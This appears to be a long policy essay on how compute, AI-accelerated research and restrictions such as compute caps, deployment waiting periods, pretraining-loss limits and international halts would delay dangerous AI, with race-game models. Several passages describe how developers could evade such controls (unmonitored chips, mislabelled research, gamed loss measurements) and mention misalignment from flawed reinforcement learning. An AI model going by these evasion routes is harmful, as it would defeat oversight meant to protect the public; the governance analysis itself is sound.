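A fall in investment would slow the growth of compute without necessarily stopping it, because chips last for several years. Suppose developers own 100 units of compute and buy another 100 during the year, doubling their stock to 200. To double it again the next year, they would have to buy 200. The following table shows the result of buying fewer than 200. It ignores wear and improvements in chips, and uses the rule that progress is proportional to the growth rate of compute.

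| Purchases in the second year | Growth in compute | Speed of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 200 units | 100% | unchanged |
| 100 units | 50% | about 58% of its earlier speed |
| 50 units | 25% | about 32% of its earlier speed |

Investment would only have to level off to delay T_c. If companies spent the same amount every year for several years, the growth rate would keep falling as the stock got larger.

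A company could soften the effect by moving chips from customers to research. A company in financial trouble might do the reverse, because customers bring in money. If it went bankrupt, another developer could buy its chips and carry on.

In this model, algorithms would keep improving even if compute stopped growing, because researchers could still run experiments on the chips they had. But the percentage improvement would shrink each year. If β is 1, for example, *A* would rise by the same amount every year instead of by the same factor.

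### AI that speeds up AI research

All of these estimates assume that compute is the limit on research. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model rules out a *software-only singularity*, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without needing more chips. In an appendix, they add human researchers to the model and get the same result, as long as the number of researchers grows about as fast as compute. AI could break this condition, because a company whose AI is good enough at research can run thousands of copies of it.

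Whether progress could then run away depends on two things that work against each other. Better AI does more research, but the remaining ideas are harder to find. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Suppose a developer buys no new chips but doubles the efficiency of its algorithms, and so doubles the amount of research labour that its AI can do. Research then goes about 1.46 (2^0.55) times as fast. If the next doubling in efficiency needs 1.3 times as much research as the last, it will take only 89% as long. Later doublings will be quicker still, so progress will accelerate on the same chips. But if the next doubling needs twice as much research, it will take 37% longer, and progress will slow until somebody buys more compute. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

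The best evidence on how much AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) summarises the main result: Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI itself, but thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

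The figure of "twice" is fairly uncertain. It comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that the company might tune its models to benchmarks less than others do.

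The lower figure may be more relevant to T_c, which depends on whichever developer gets there first. If Anthropic was partly catching up, the frontier would have accelerated less than Anthropic did. But if Anthropic now leads and keeps up this pace, its own rate is the relevant one.

Outsiders also have to take much of the evidence on trust. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that Anthropic's stated reason was to avoid helping other developers go faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks. METR reported finding no clear bottlenecks, which matters if true because a bottleneck is the main thing that might stop the loop from speeding up further. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the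 most important parts of model training without human help.

Some forecasters nevertheless changed their minds sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that METR's figures imply progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November 2026. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, though they urgently recommend one.

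### Other explanations for the acceleration

METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but companies also use compute for experiments. Tadepalli argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have had a strong incentive to give them more compute to test their ideas. Once he accounts for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

Greenblatt's formula suggests how this can happen. Doubling both research labour and research compute doubles the speed of software progress, but doubling labour alone makes it only 1.46 times as fast, so less than half of the gain would come without the extra compute. This is an argument about incentives, not a measurement of what Anthropic did, though a company would plausibly behave this way. If Anthropic did, compute still limits research, and people who control compute can still slow it.

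Alternatively, a new training method may have caused most of the acceleration. Around 2024, developers began using large amounts of reinforcement learning, a kind of trial-and-error training, to make models reason through problems step by step. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as others. Those three measures mostly covered programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. The fourth, which gave models only five attempts to submit working code, showed no acceleration.

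The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI's models account for the 2024 acceleration, and that Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. So Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reasoning later than OpenAI did. Nobody credited the first speed-up to AI agents doing research, since the agents of 2024 were not good enough. This explanation seems to me a serious alternative to METR's, at least for the start of the acceleration, and it fits METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025.

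### The fall in pretraining loss

More evidence of acceleration came from OpenAI in November 2026. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and pretraining *loss* measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's figures for this loss and argued that developers should use it to compare models and to inform shared safety standards.

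*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers 13 models that OpenAI tested on a fixed sample of its own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. This acceleration is surprising because a steady increase in compute normally brings smaller and smaller reductions in loss.

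This does not mean that AI is becoming more capable seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar loss despite being almost three years apart, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) adds that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Broader indexes of capability show no matching break in trend. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports METR's tentative explanation for this gap, which is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

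The cause of the break is also in dispute. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, using compute that had built up in the meantime. In this account, the company was using up an *overhang*, potential that builds up while progress is held back and then allows a quick catch-up. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

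The loss figures are therefore weak evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. They do suggest that a single developer's progress can change pace abruptly, and that forecasts that extend a smooth curve could be far off in either direction.

### Who can move the date if the loop is strong

If AI does most of the research, T_c depends more on how developers use the compute they already have than on how much new compute investors fund. A developer with an AI capable enough at research could use more of its existing chips to run copies of that AI and test their ideas. Those copies could improve the algorithms, which would let the same chips support more research.

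Investors would then have less power over the date, because their decisions take a year or two to have much effect. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, developers have already installed or ordered most of the chips that their first superhuman AI researcher will use. A fall in investment next year might delay later progress considerably but barely delay that milestone.

The people who allocate compute inside a company would have more power, at least over that company's progress. They could move chips from capability research to safety research next week, and a regulator with access to the company's records could require them to. Proposals to cap the share of compute used to improve capabilities, or to make companies wait before using a new model for research, rely on this control. Tadepalli also thinks his analysis favours regulations that restrict research compute.

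Companies may not use this power. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Amodei urged the industry in September to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". METR was then midway through a study of how much faster his own company was going. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped that part of the study before METR reached a conclusion.

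## How many months particular restrictions would add

Forecasters estimate that several restrictions on AI development would each delay T_c by anywhere from two or three days to about a year. A long international halt could delay it far more. Each estimate compares a future with the restriction to one in which nobody deliberately slows AI down. Without a deliberate slowdown, Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

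These are delays to other milestones, because nobody can say exactly when AI becomes dangerous. One milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, and another is "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" (TED-AI), which could do nearly all white-collar work. Some forecasters use superintelligence or an *intelligence explosion*, the period of very rapid progress they expect once AI does AI research. T_c could coincide with any of these, and a restriction that stays in force usually delays the later ones by more.

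### A cap on research compute

A compute cap limits the share of its computing power that a company may spend on making AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research and 19% on serving customers. Under a cap, the company would move chips from capabilities research to serving customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year.

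Going from 64% to 15% leaves capabilities researchers with less than a quarter of their chips, but the delay is only a year because the company keeps buying more. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), which adapts the AI Futures Project's model, reports that both versions assume compute grows by about 180% a year, or 2.8-fold. At that rate, 15% of the company's chips in 17 months will be as many as 64% of its chips today. So a capped company always has about as much research compute as it would otherwise have had 17 months earlier. The delay to AI itself can be shorter, since the company keeps the models and algorithms it already has.

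Another estimate gives a similar delay. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* finds that a company with a tenth of the research compute would go through the intelligence explosion about six times more slowly, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. If the same relationship holds for smaller cuts, a cut from 64% to 15% would make the explosion about three times slower. An explosion that would have taken six months would take eighteen.

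To check compliance with the cap, each company would record who ran each job on its chips, for how long, and with what code and data. AI classifiers and people would then sort the jobs. Any job that makes AI more capable would count towards the cap, even if it also helped safety. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as not improving capabilities. An outside auditor would verify all this.

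A company could cheat by running experiments on chips outside the logging system, or by labelling capabilities research as safety research. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that it could also pay an outside firm to generate training data with the company's models and send the data back. In supplements on the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen concede that the basic procedure could not verify a slowdown if companies were under strong pressure to cheat. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company capped at 15% could be using 21%, two-fifths more than allowed.

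The AI Futures Project also suggests a stricter version for when AI can fully automate software engineering. Companies would have to spend at least 70% of their compute on customers and 25% on safety research, leaving 5% for capabilities. To avoid arguments about what counts as safety research, they would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25%. A company that used that share for capabilities research would use its own compute and share the benefits with its competitors. The group still assumes that the safety research would produce enough ideas useful for capabilities to be worth another 5% of compute.

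Requiring safety research without limiting capabilities research might not delay AI capabilities. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its chips between capabilities research, safety research and serving customers. If the company does more safety research using chips that would have served customers, it reaches every level of capability on the same date as before. It gets there later only if it takes chips from capabilities research.

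The delay a restriction adds also depends on when it starts. IFP, a think tank, proposes shifting resources away from automated AI research only once that research crosses a risk threshold. Such a rule imposes no burden if the risk never appears, but it adds no delay until the threshold is crossed, and by then there may be little progress left to slow down.

### Waiting periods

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes that a company wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day version.

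Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months and TED-AI by about three and a half to five months. For a 14-day wait, the estimated delays are about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days.

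These delays are fairly small because research continues during the wait. The company simply uses its previous model, which is only slightly behind. Suppose that a new model lets researchers work twice as fast as the old one did. In 60 days with the old model, they do what would have taken 30 days with the new one, so the wait costs them 30 days. In general,

delay per new model = length of the wait × (1 − old speed ÷ new speed).

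A 60-day wait delays research by about five days if the new model makes research 10% faster, and by 45 days if it makes research four times as fast.

The total can still exceed 60 days because the company has to wait again after every new model. Four models that each doubled the speed of research would add 120 days, close to Gould and Bostock's figure. This example is simplified, since Lifland's calculation applies the wait to every small improvement, which he calls a generous assumption.

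Gould and Bostock compare their result with Amodei's hope that slowing down could provide an extra year or two. They calculate that a 60-day wait adds 2.1 days of delay per day of waiting. At that rate, a year's delay would require a wait of nearly six months. The wait would probably have to be longer, because a 14-day wait adds 2.6 days of delay per day, which suggests that the rate falls as the wait gets longer.

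The AI Futures Project suggests a rule that only models that finished training at least nine months ago can do AI research. If a company trained a new model every three months and each doubled the speed of research, its researchers would be three models behind and working at an eighth of the speed the newest model would allow. The rule would slow research much less if new models were hardly better than old ones. The group sees this as an advantage, since people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself should expect the rule to be a small burden.

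An auditor could check a waiting period without seeing the model. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that the company send the auditor a *hash* of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights. The wait would start when the auditor receives the hash. During the wait, the company could test the model for safety and keep training it, but could not otherwise use it internally. The minimum wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90.

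A company might try to avoid the wait by training a series of models, each only a little better than the last, and claiming that none was significantly more capable. annawang's version compares each new model with the last one to complete its wait, so small improvements would eventually add up to a model the rule covers. A harder problem is that a company could secretly use a new model on chips that nobody monitors. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every restriction on AI research has this problem, so even a rule that isn't about compute requires auditors to know what the company's chips are doing.

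### Restrictions on pretraining

A company could also postpone a large pretraining run. Lifland's model implies that a six-week delay to one run, with other research continuing, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Researchers can keep improving algorithms and later stages of training in the meantime, and use the idle chips for experiments. When the run starts, it benefits from six more weeks of research. Auditors with access to the compute logs could confirm that the run started late, but they might not know whether the company had been ready to start it earlier.

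The limits on pretraining loss that Pachocki proposes could last much longer. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his suggestion that developers agree not to go below a certain loss until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI. For example, they might first need to find a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" once loss falls to around 0.68 to 0.7, but does not name an exact limit.

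A limit has no effect until a company's models reach it, which could now happen quickly. If developers set the limit 0.05 below the loss of their present models, reaching it would take about four months at the recent rate of progress. At the rate before February 2026, as measured by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, it would have taken more than two years.

Under a limit on pretraining loss, companies could still improve their models through reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives figures from Kaplan's reply to Pachocki. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than its o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of overall capability, against 149 for o3, so the limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also worries that a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to cause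 misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

How much a loss limit would delay T_c depends on how far companies can get without better pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that further training could turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. If so, a limit might hardly delay that milestone. If better pretraining is essential, the limit could hold AI below the dangerous level for as long as developers kept to it.

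Companies could also make their loss look worse than it is. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter "Z". It would assign zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its measured loss would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily catch this trick but might miss subtler ones. To catch those, they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little more to reveal hidden abilities.

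Comparing companies fairly would also take some work. Models process text in pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. This lowers their loss per token, so Anthropic's models would seem closer to the limit than they are. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could solve this fairly easily by testing every company's models on a shared dataset.

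### Why a two-week wait can do more than a six-week delay

Postponing one training run by six weeks adds only two or three days before TED-AI, since the delay happens once and affects one part of research. A two-week waiting period adds about a month because it applies to every new model and slows all the research those models would have done. A cap adds more time than either because it affects every experiment and training run for as long as it lasts.

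| Restriction | What research continues with | When it applies | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to a pretraining run | Existing models and nearly all other research | Once | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Slightly older models | After every new model | About 2 weeks to a superhuman AI researcher, 4 weeks to TED-AI, 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60-day waiting period | Older models | After every new model | About 2 months to a superhuman AI researcher, 3.5 months to TED-AI, 126 days to superintelligence |
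| Limit on pretraining loss | Reinforcement learning and better algorithms | Once models reach the limit | Depends on whether better pretraining is essential |
| 15% cap on research compute | 15% of compute | Continuously | About a year to the intelligence explosion |

The restrictions also add time at different points. A cap takes chips away immediately, so the AI Futures Project expects most of the extra time to come while AI is still relatively weak. A waiting period has little effect at first, when each model speeds up research only slightly, and more effect later. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) think caps are about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally use both.

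### One model behind most of the estimates

All the delays in the table come from the AI Futures Project or from people using its model, so Gould and Bostock's result does not independently confirm Lifland's. Lifland's figures are the middle of wide ranges, and Larsen and Dean say they are not very confident in any particular detail of their proposal.

The results depend heavily on how quickly AI gets better at judging which research is worth doing. In ronbodkin's version, this judgement improves only a sixth as fast as in the AI Futures Project's model, because it is hard to measure whether an improvement on a test will be valuable in real use. With no restrictions, ronbodkin's version predicts TED-AI in February 2029, or in June 2027 if the faster rate is used. Changing this one assumption therefore moves the date by 20 months, more than the estimated effect of the 15% cap.

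The model also needs an estimate of how far today's AI is from automating software engineering. The forecasters first based this estimate on time horizons, but nobody knows what time horizon would be enough. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer to start from how much AI already speeds up engineers. If AI makes them 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5. The forecasters estimate how long this gain takes to double, then extend the trend until AI could do the whole job. If the trend is wrong, the intelligence explosion may begin much earlier or later than forecast, and a cap that starts in January 2027 would have a different effect.

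The estimate also assumes that compute grows by 180% a year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between starting a project and deploying the result. If growth fell to 100% a year, a capped company would be 25 months behind on research compute instead of 17, so the cap would probably cause a longer delay.

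The best choice of restriction also depends on why AI research is speeding up. If much of the speedup comes from extra compute, as Tadepalli argues, caps look better relative to waiting periods. If AI can soon improve its own algorithms with few experiments, keeping the newest models out of research becomes more important.

The ranking of restrictions by how much time they would add is probably more reliable than the estimates in months. Delaying a single training run should add less time than a rule that slows every generation of models, however fast AI research moves. But it is much harder to know whether a 15% cap would add six months or two years.

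### A long international halt

A halt would stop progress at the frontier instead of slowing it. In the simplest version that the AI Futures Project describes, the US government would require companies to use all their compute to serve customers. The companies could not train new frontier models. Their engineers could still find ways to run existing models more efficiently, and the companies might generate data for later training.

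If the United States halted alone, the group estimates that China would catch up in about a year. The American lead is only about four to eight months, but Chinese developers learn much from American models and algorithms, so they would slow down too. Since T_c depends on whichever country gets there first, a halt by the United States alone would probably delay it by about a year. An international agreement could add years, potentially decades.

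MIRI's draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would stop dangerous advances in AI capabilities until development could proceed without catastrophic risks. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the size of training runs and banned research leading towards superintelligence. Its members would track AI chips and check what they were used for. People could keep using today's safe applications.

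The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* describes year by year how governments could work together to slow AI development. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that it is a recommendation and not a prediction. Under Plan A, developers would have to make all AI research public, which would discourage them from racing ahead and make violations easier to spot. Governments would modify chips so that they could run existing models but not train new ones. Later, independent assessors could allow more development when developers made a strong case that it was safe.

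The obvious way to evade either plan is to train models on secret chips, so rival governments would have to find ways to detect them. The AI Futures Project thinks that if countries agreed to halt without preparing first, they might have to shut down most of their chips for a while, because they would have no better way to check that the others were complying.

A halt can therefore last for as long as governments agree to it and enforce it. But ten years without new frontier models would not necessarily delay T_c by ten years, because progress could be unusually fast afterwards.

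### How much of the delay would last

The speed of progress after a halt depends on the overhang, the unused potential that builds up during the halt. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that limits on training compute lead to rapid progress later only if someone suddenly lifts or evades them and developers can catch up with where they would have been without the limits.

At the extremes, progress could resume at its old rate, so that the whole delay remains, or jump straight back to the old curve. In the earlier example, AI becomes dangerous at the end of 2029. If governments stop progress at the end of 2027, two years of progress are still to go, and the table shows the new T_c.

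| What happens after the halt | Halt lasts one year | Halt lasts three years |
|---|---|---|
| Progress resumes at its old rate | End of 2030 (1 year later) | End of 2032 (3 years later) |
| Developers immediately recover half the lost progress | Mid-2030 (6 months later) | Mid-2031 (18 months later) |
| Progress jumps back to the old curve | End of 2029 (no delay) | End of 2030 (1 year later) |

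Even if developers catch up completely, the three-year halt still delays T_c by a year, because AI does not reach the dangerous level while the halt is in force. Catching up could more easily erase the delay from a short halt that ends well before T_c. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that stopping and restarting too early could leave people with no more time in the critical period than if they had not stopped, and possibly less.

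What builds up during a restriction depends on what people can still do. Larsen and colleagues point out that under a loss limit, companies can still find better algorithms but can't fully use them. A compute cap leaves them with chips they could move back to research. A waiting period creates a stock of finished models that researchers are not yet using, but a 60-day wait limits this stock to 60 days' worth.

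The delay from a full halt probably depends mostly on whether companies keep buying chips. Suppose that in an ordinary year compute would grow 2.8-fold and algorithms would become three times as efficient, together multiplying what developers can achieve by 8.4. If companies keep buying chips during a one-year halt but research stops, developers resume with 2.8 times as much compute and the same algorithms. On a scale where equal multiplications count as equal progress, they can recover just under half of the lost year as soon as they have trained a new model.

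They might then recover much of the rest. With 2.8 times as many chips, they could run more experiments than before the halt, and in the model of Whitfill and colleagues this would speed up algorithmic progress within months. If chip purchases had also stopped, progress would resume at something closer to its old rate.

AI development has never resumed after a long halt, so the evidence about how quickly it would catch up is indirect. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* argues that the AI boom after ChatGPT was fast because it drew on existing capacity, including an enormous semiconductor industry. The sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss is an even closer parallel, if gw is right that it happened because the company was catching up. The post-war recoveries of Germany and Japan, which took years, are a looser parallel.

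To catch up after a halt, developers would need three to four months for a large training run, and years to build the missing data centres if construction had stopped. They would therefore probably recover a substantial part of the lost time if the halt had let them keep buying chips, but most of the delay would remain if it had also stopped purchases.

Governments can also reduce the jump by lifting a restriction gradually. The essay on how to slow AI progress recommends caps that rise over time and a tax on research compute below the cap, with a separate limit on individual training runs in case companies evade the other measures. A restriction that collapses suddenly is harder to plan for. The AI Futures Project warns that chips left unused under an international agreement could fuel a very fast intelligence explosion if the agreement broke down. Plan A therefore includes "mutually assured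 compute destruction", which is meant to stop countries from using those chips.

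## Why each developer may be unable to move a date that all of them set

Any AI company could adopt a compute cap or a long waiting period tomorrow. The usual explanation for why companies hesitate is that, although developers set T_c together, a company that stops alone can delay it only by about the length of its lead, and loses that lead by doing so. This is also the best defence of the premise that nobody can move T_c.

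In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the signatories thought no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

### A race between two developers

Suppose two equally advanced companies, A and B, are competing to build powerful AI, and the winner gets a prize worth 100. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, and there is a 40% chance of a catastrophe that destroys the prize. If both slow down, each still has an even chance of winning, but alignment researchers have more time, so the chance of catastrophe falls to 10%. If only one slows down, the other is sure to win, and T_c hardly moves, so the chance of catastrophe falls only to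 35%.

A company's payoff is the prize multiplied by its chance of winning and by the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. Each cell gives A's payoff first and then B's:

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 45, 45 | 0, 65 |
| A races | 65, 0 | 30, 30 |

If B slows down, A gets 45 by slowing down too and 65 by racing. If B races, A gets nothing by slowing down and 30 by racing. Whatever B does, A does better by racing, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 30 each, although each would get 45 if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

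The numbers are invented, but the result depends mainly on two conditions. A company that slows down alone loses the prize, and its slowing down makes the world only slightly safer. A company three years ahead would face a different choice, because it could slow down for a year or two and still win.

### When slowing down becomes worthwhile

The companies might agree to share the prize, for example by owning stock in each other. Suppose the winner gets 60 and the loser 40. Racing against a rival that has slowed down is now worth 39 (65% of 60), less than the 45 from slowing down as well. But slowing down while the rival races is worth 26, less than the 30 from racing as well. Each company now does best by copying the other, so both could end up racing or both could slow down, depending on what each expects the other to do. With these numbers, both race if the loser gets less than about 31,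 and both slow down if the loser gets more than about 46.

The companies might also lose more than the prize in a catastrophe, which could destroy their existing businesses or kill their staff. If each company would lose a further 100 in a catastrophe, it gets 35 when both slow down and 30 when it races against a slower rival, so neither wants to break away from a joint slowdown. But if its rival races, a company gets −10 by racing and −35 by slowing down, so it still races.

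Slowing down while a rival races lowers the chance of catastrophe by only five percentage points, so a company would do it only if the extra loss exceeded 600, six times the prize. If slowing down alone did not lower the chance at all, no loss would be large enough. People who run AI companies can therefore sincerely fear extinction, want everyone to slow down, and still see no point in slowing down first.

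The companies could also make their behaviour conditional. Suppose each promises to slow down for as long as the other does. If B secretly races and A notices in time, A starts racing again and both get 30. If A does not notice, B gets 65. So if A has a probability *q* of noticing in time, B can expect

65 − 35 × *q*

from cheating, against 45 from keeping its promise. B does better to keep it if *q* is at least 57%. This works even in the original game, where the winner takes everything and a catastrophe costs nothing beyond the prize, provided that A can check what B is doing.

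### Two theories of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known formal model of such a race, is much older than the present competition. In the model, several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI, and each can improve its chance of finishing first by skimping on safety. At the Nash equilibrium, where no team would gain by changing its choice alone, adding teams or enmity between them can make a disaster more likely, especially if winning depends more on taking risks than on skill. More surprisingly, the danger also grows as the teams learn more about each other. For example, a team might discover that it is slightly behind and drop a precaution it would otherwise have kept.

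The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which models two firms that can change speed at any time. Each firm chooses a speed between zero (a pause) and one (racing), while safety improves at a fixed speed *g* between zero and one. There is no danger while the more advanced firm's AI stays within what safety can handle. Once it goes further, a disaster could happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. Until a disaster happens, a firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

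The firms can race forever, or they can follow a strategy that Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, in which a firm that is behind races to catch up. The leader goes a certain distance beyond what is safe, then waits for either safety or its rival to catch up. Once the firms are level with each other and with safety, they advance only as fast as safety does.

Pacing costs the firms some growth but protects them from disaster. Let *k* be the rate at which both firms' profits would grow if both raced. If the risk is constant once AI has outrun safety, both firms are better off pacing when

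risk of disaster per year ≥ (1 − *g*) × *k*.

For example, suppose profits would grow by 20% a year in a race and safety improves at half the maximum speed. Pacing then costs the firms 10 percentage points of growth, which is worthwhile if racing would carry at least about a 10% risk of disaster a year.

One firm might still be tempted to break away, so Fudenberg and Koh also work out which strategies are stable. The firms race at low risk, either racing or pacing can be stable at intermediate risk, and only pacing is stable at high risk. Faster progress on safety and greater patience also favour pacing, but even very fast safety progress does not guarantee it.

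This challenges the fourth premise, because the firms in the model care only about profit and no government intervenes. If AI company leaders believed the danger to their own businesses was great enough, they could delay T_c out of self-interest. But nobody knows the true risk, and a company that underestimates it may race when pacing would have been more profitable. There are also more AI companies than the two in the model.

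The two theories differ on the effect of information about rivals. Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, since a firm that can hide its progress for longer can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This is probably because each team in Armstrong and colleagues' model decides only once how much risk to take, so knowledge about rivals can only influence that decision, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can keep watching and reacting, which makes breaking away less profitable. Real companies can react too, so more openness about what they have built would probably help them sustain pacing.

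### Stopping alone, or saving the lead for later

In the autumn of 2026, people who worry about AI risk argued publicly about whether a company should stop even if its rivals will not. The blogger Scott Alexander criticised a strategy he called SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes his definition, under which companies that take alignment seriously must stop even if others carry on, their worried employees should resign, and worried countries should restrict AI even if others do not.

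Alexander's first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, but he thinks it probably won't happen. His fallback is "Plan C", which Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, describes in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026). Under this plan, the companies that care about alignment race to widen their lead over those that don't. When AI is about to become dangerous, they agree among themselves to pause and work on making one AI as safe as possible. They release it just before the other companies catch up.

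A company with a lead has good reason to save it until AI systems are nearly dangerous. Researchers can learn more about dangerous AI from such systems, which could also do much of the alignment research. A company that pauses early may have no lead left by the time a pause would be most useful.

But building a lead and then using it to wait does not delay T_c as a joint pause would. Suppose the runner-up will reach the dangerous level at the end of 2029. A leader that is three months ahead could get there at the end of September but wait until the end of the year. The leader gains three months with a nearly dangerous AI, which may be very valuable, but T_c is still the end of 2029, as it would have been if the leader had never pulled ahead. If the leader's progress also gives its rivals ideas or helps them raise money, the runner-up could reach the dangerous level sooner, and T_c could come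 earlier.

The lead may also be very short. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) argues that Anthropic is following a plan of this kind and, on present evidence, will have a lead of less than a month. If alignment is three years behind, a month covers less than 3% of the gap.

Vitalik's main objection is that every company or country can reason this way, telling itself that it is the responsible one and must get ahead of the others. If they all do so, they race, and may lose the trust they would need for a late pause. Vitalik sees little practical difference between Plan C and an openly nationalistic plan for the United States to win.

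Alexander replied that careful companies might fail to agree on a pause, but that people should not respond by pressing the better side to surrender. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes his argument that someone can hate war without asking Ukraine to lay down its arms, and can favour nuclear disarmament without wanting one country to disarm alone. Pace answers with the analogy of a militia that plans to overthrow the Mexican government before the drug cartels can, and to restore democracy afterwards. He asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the militia or arrest its members too.

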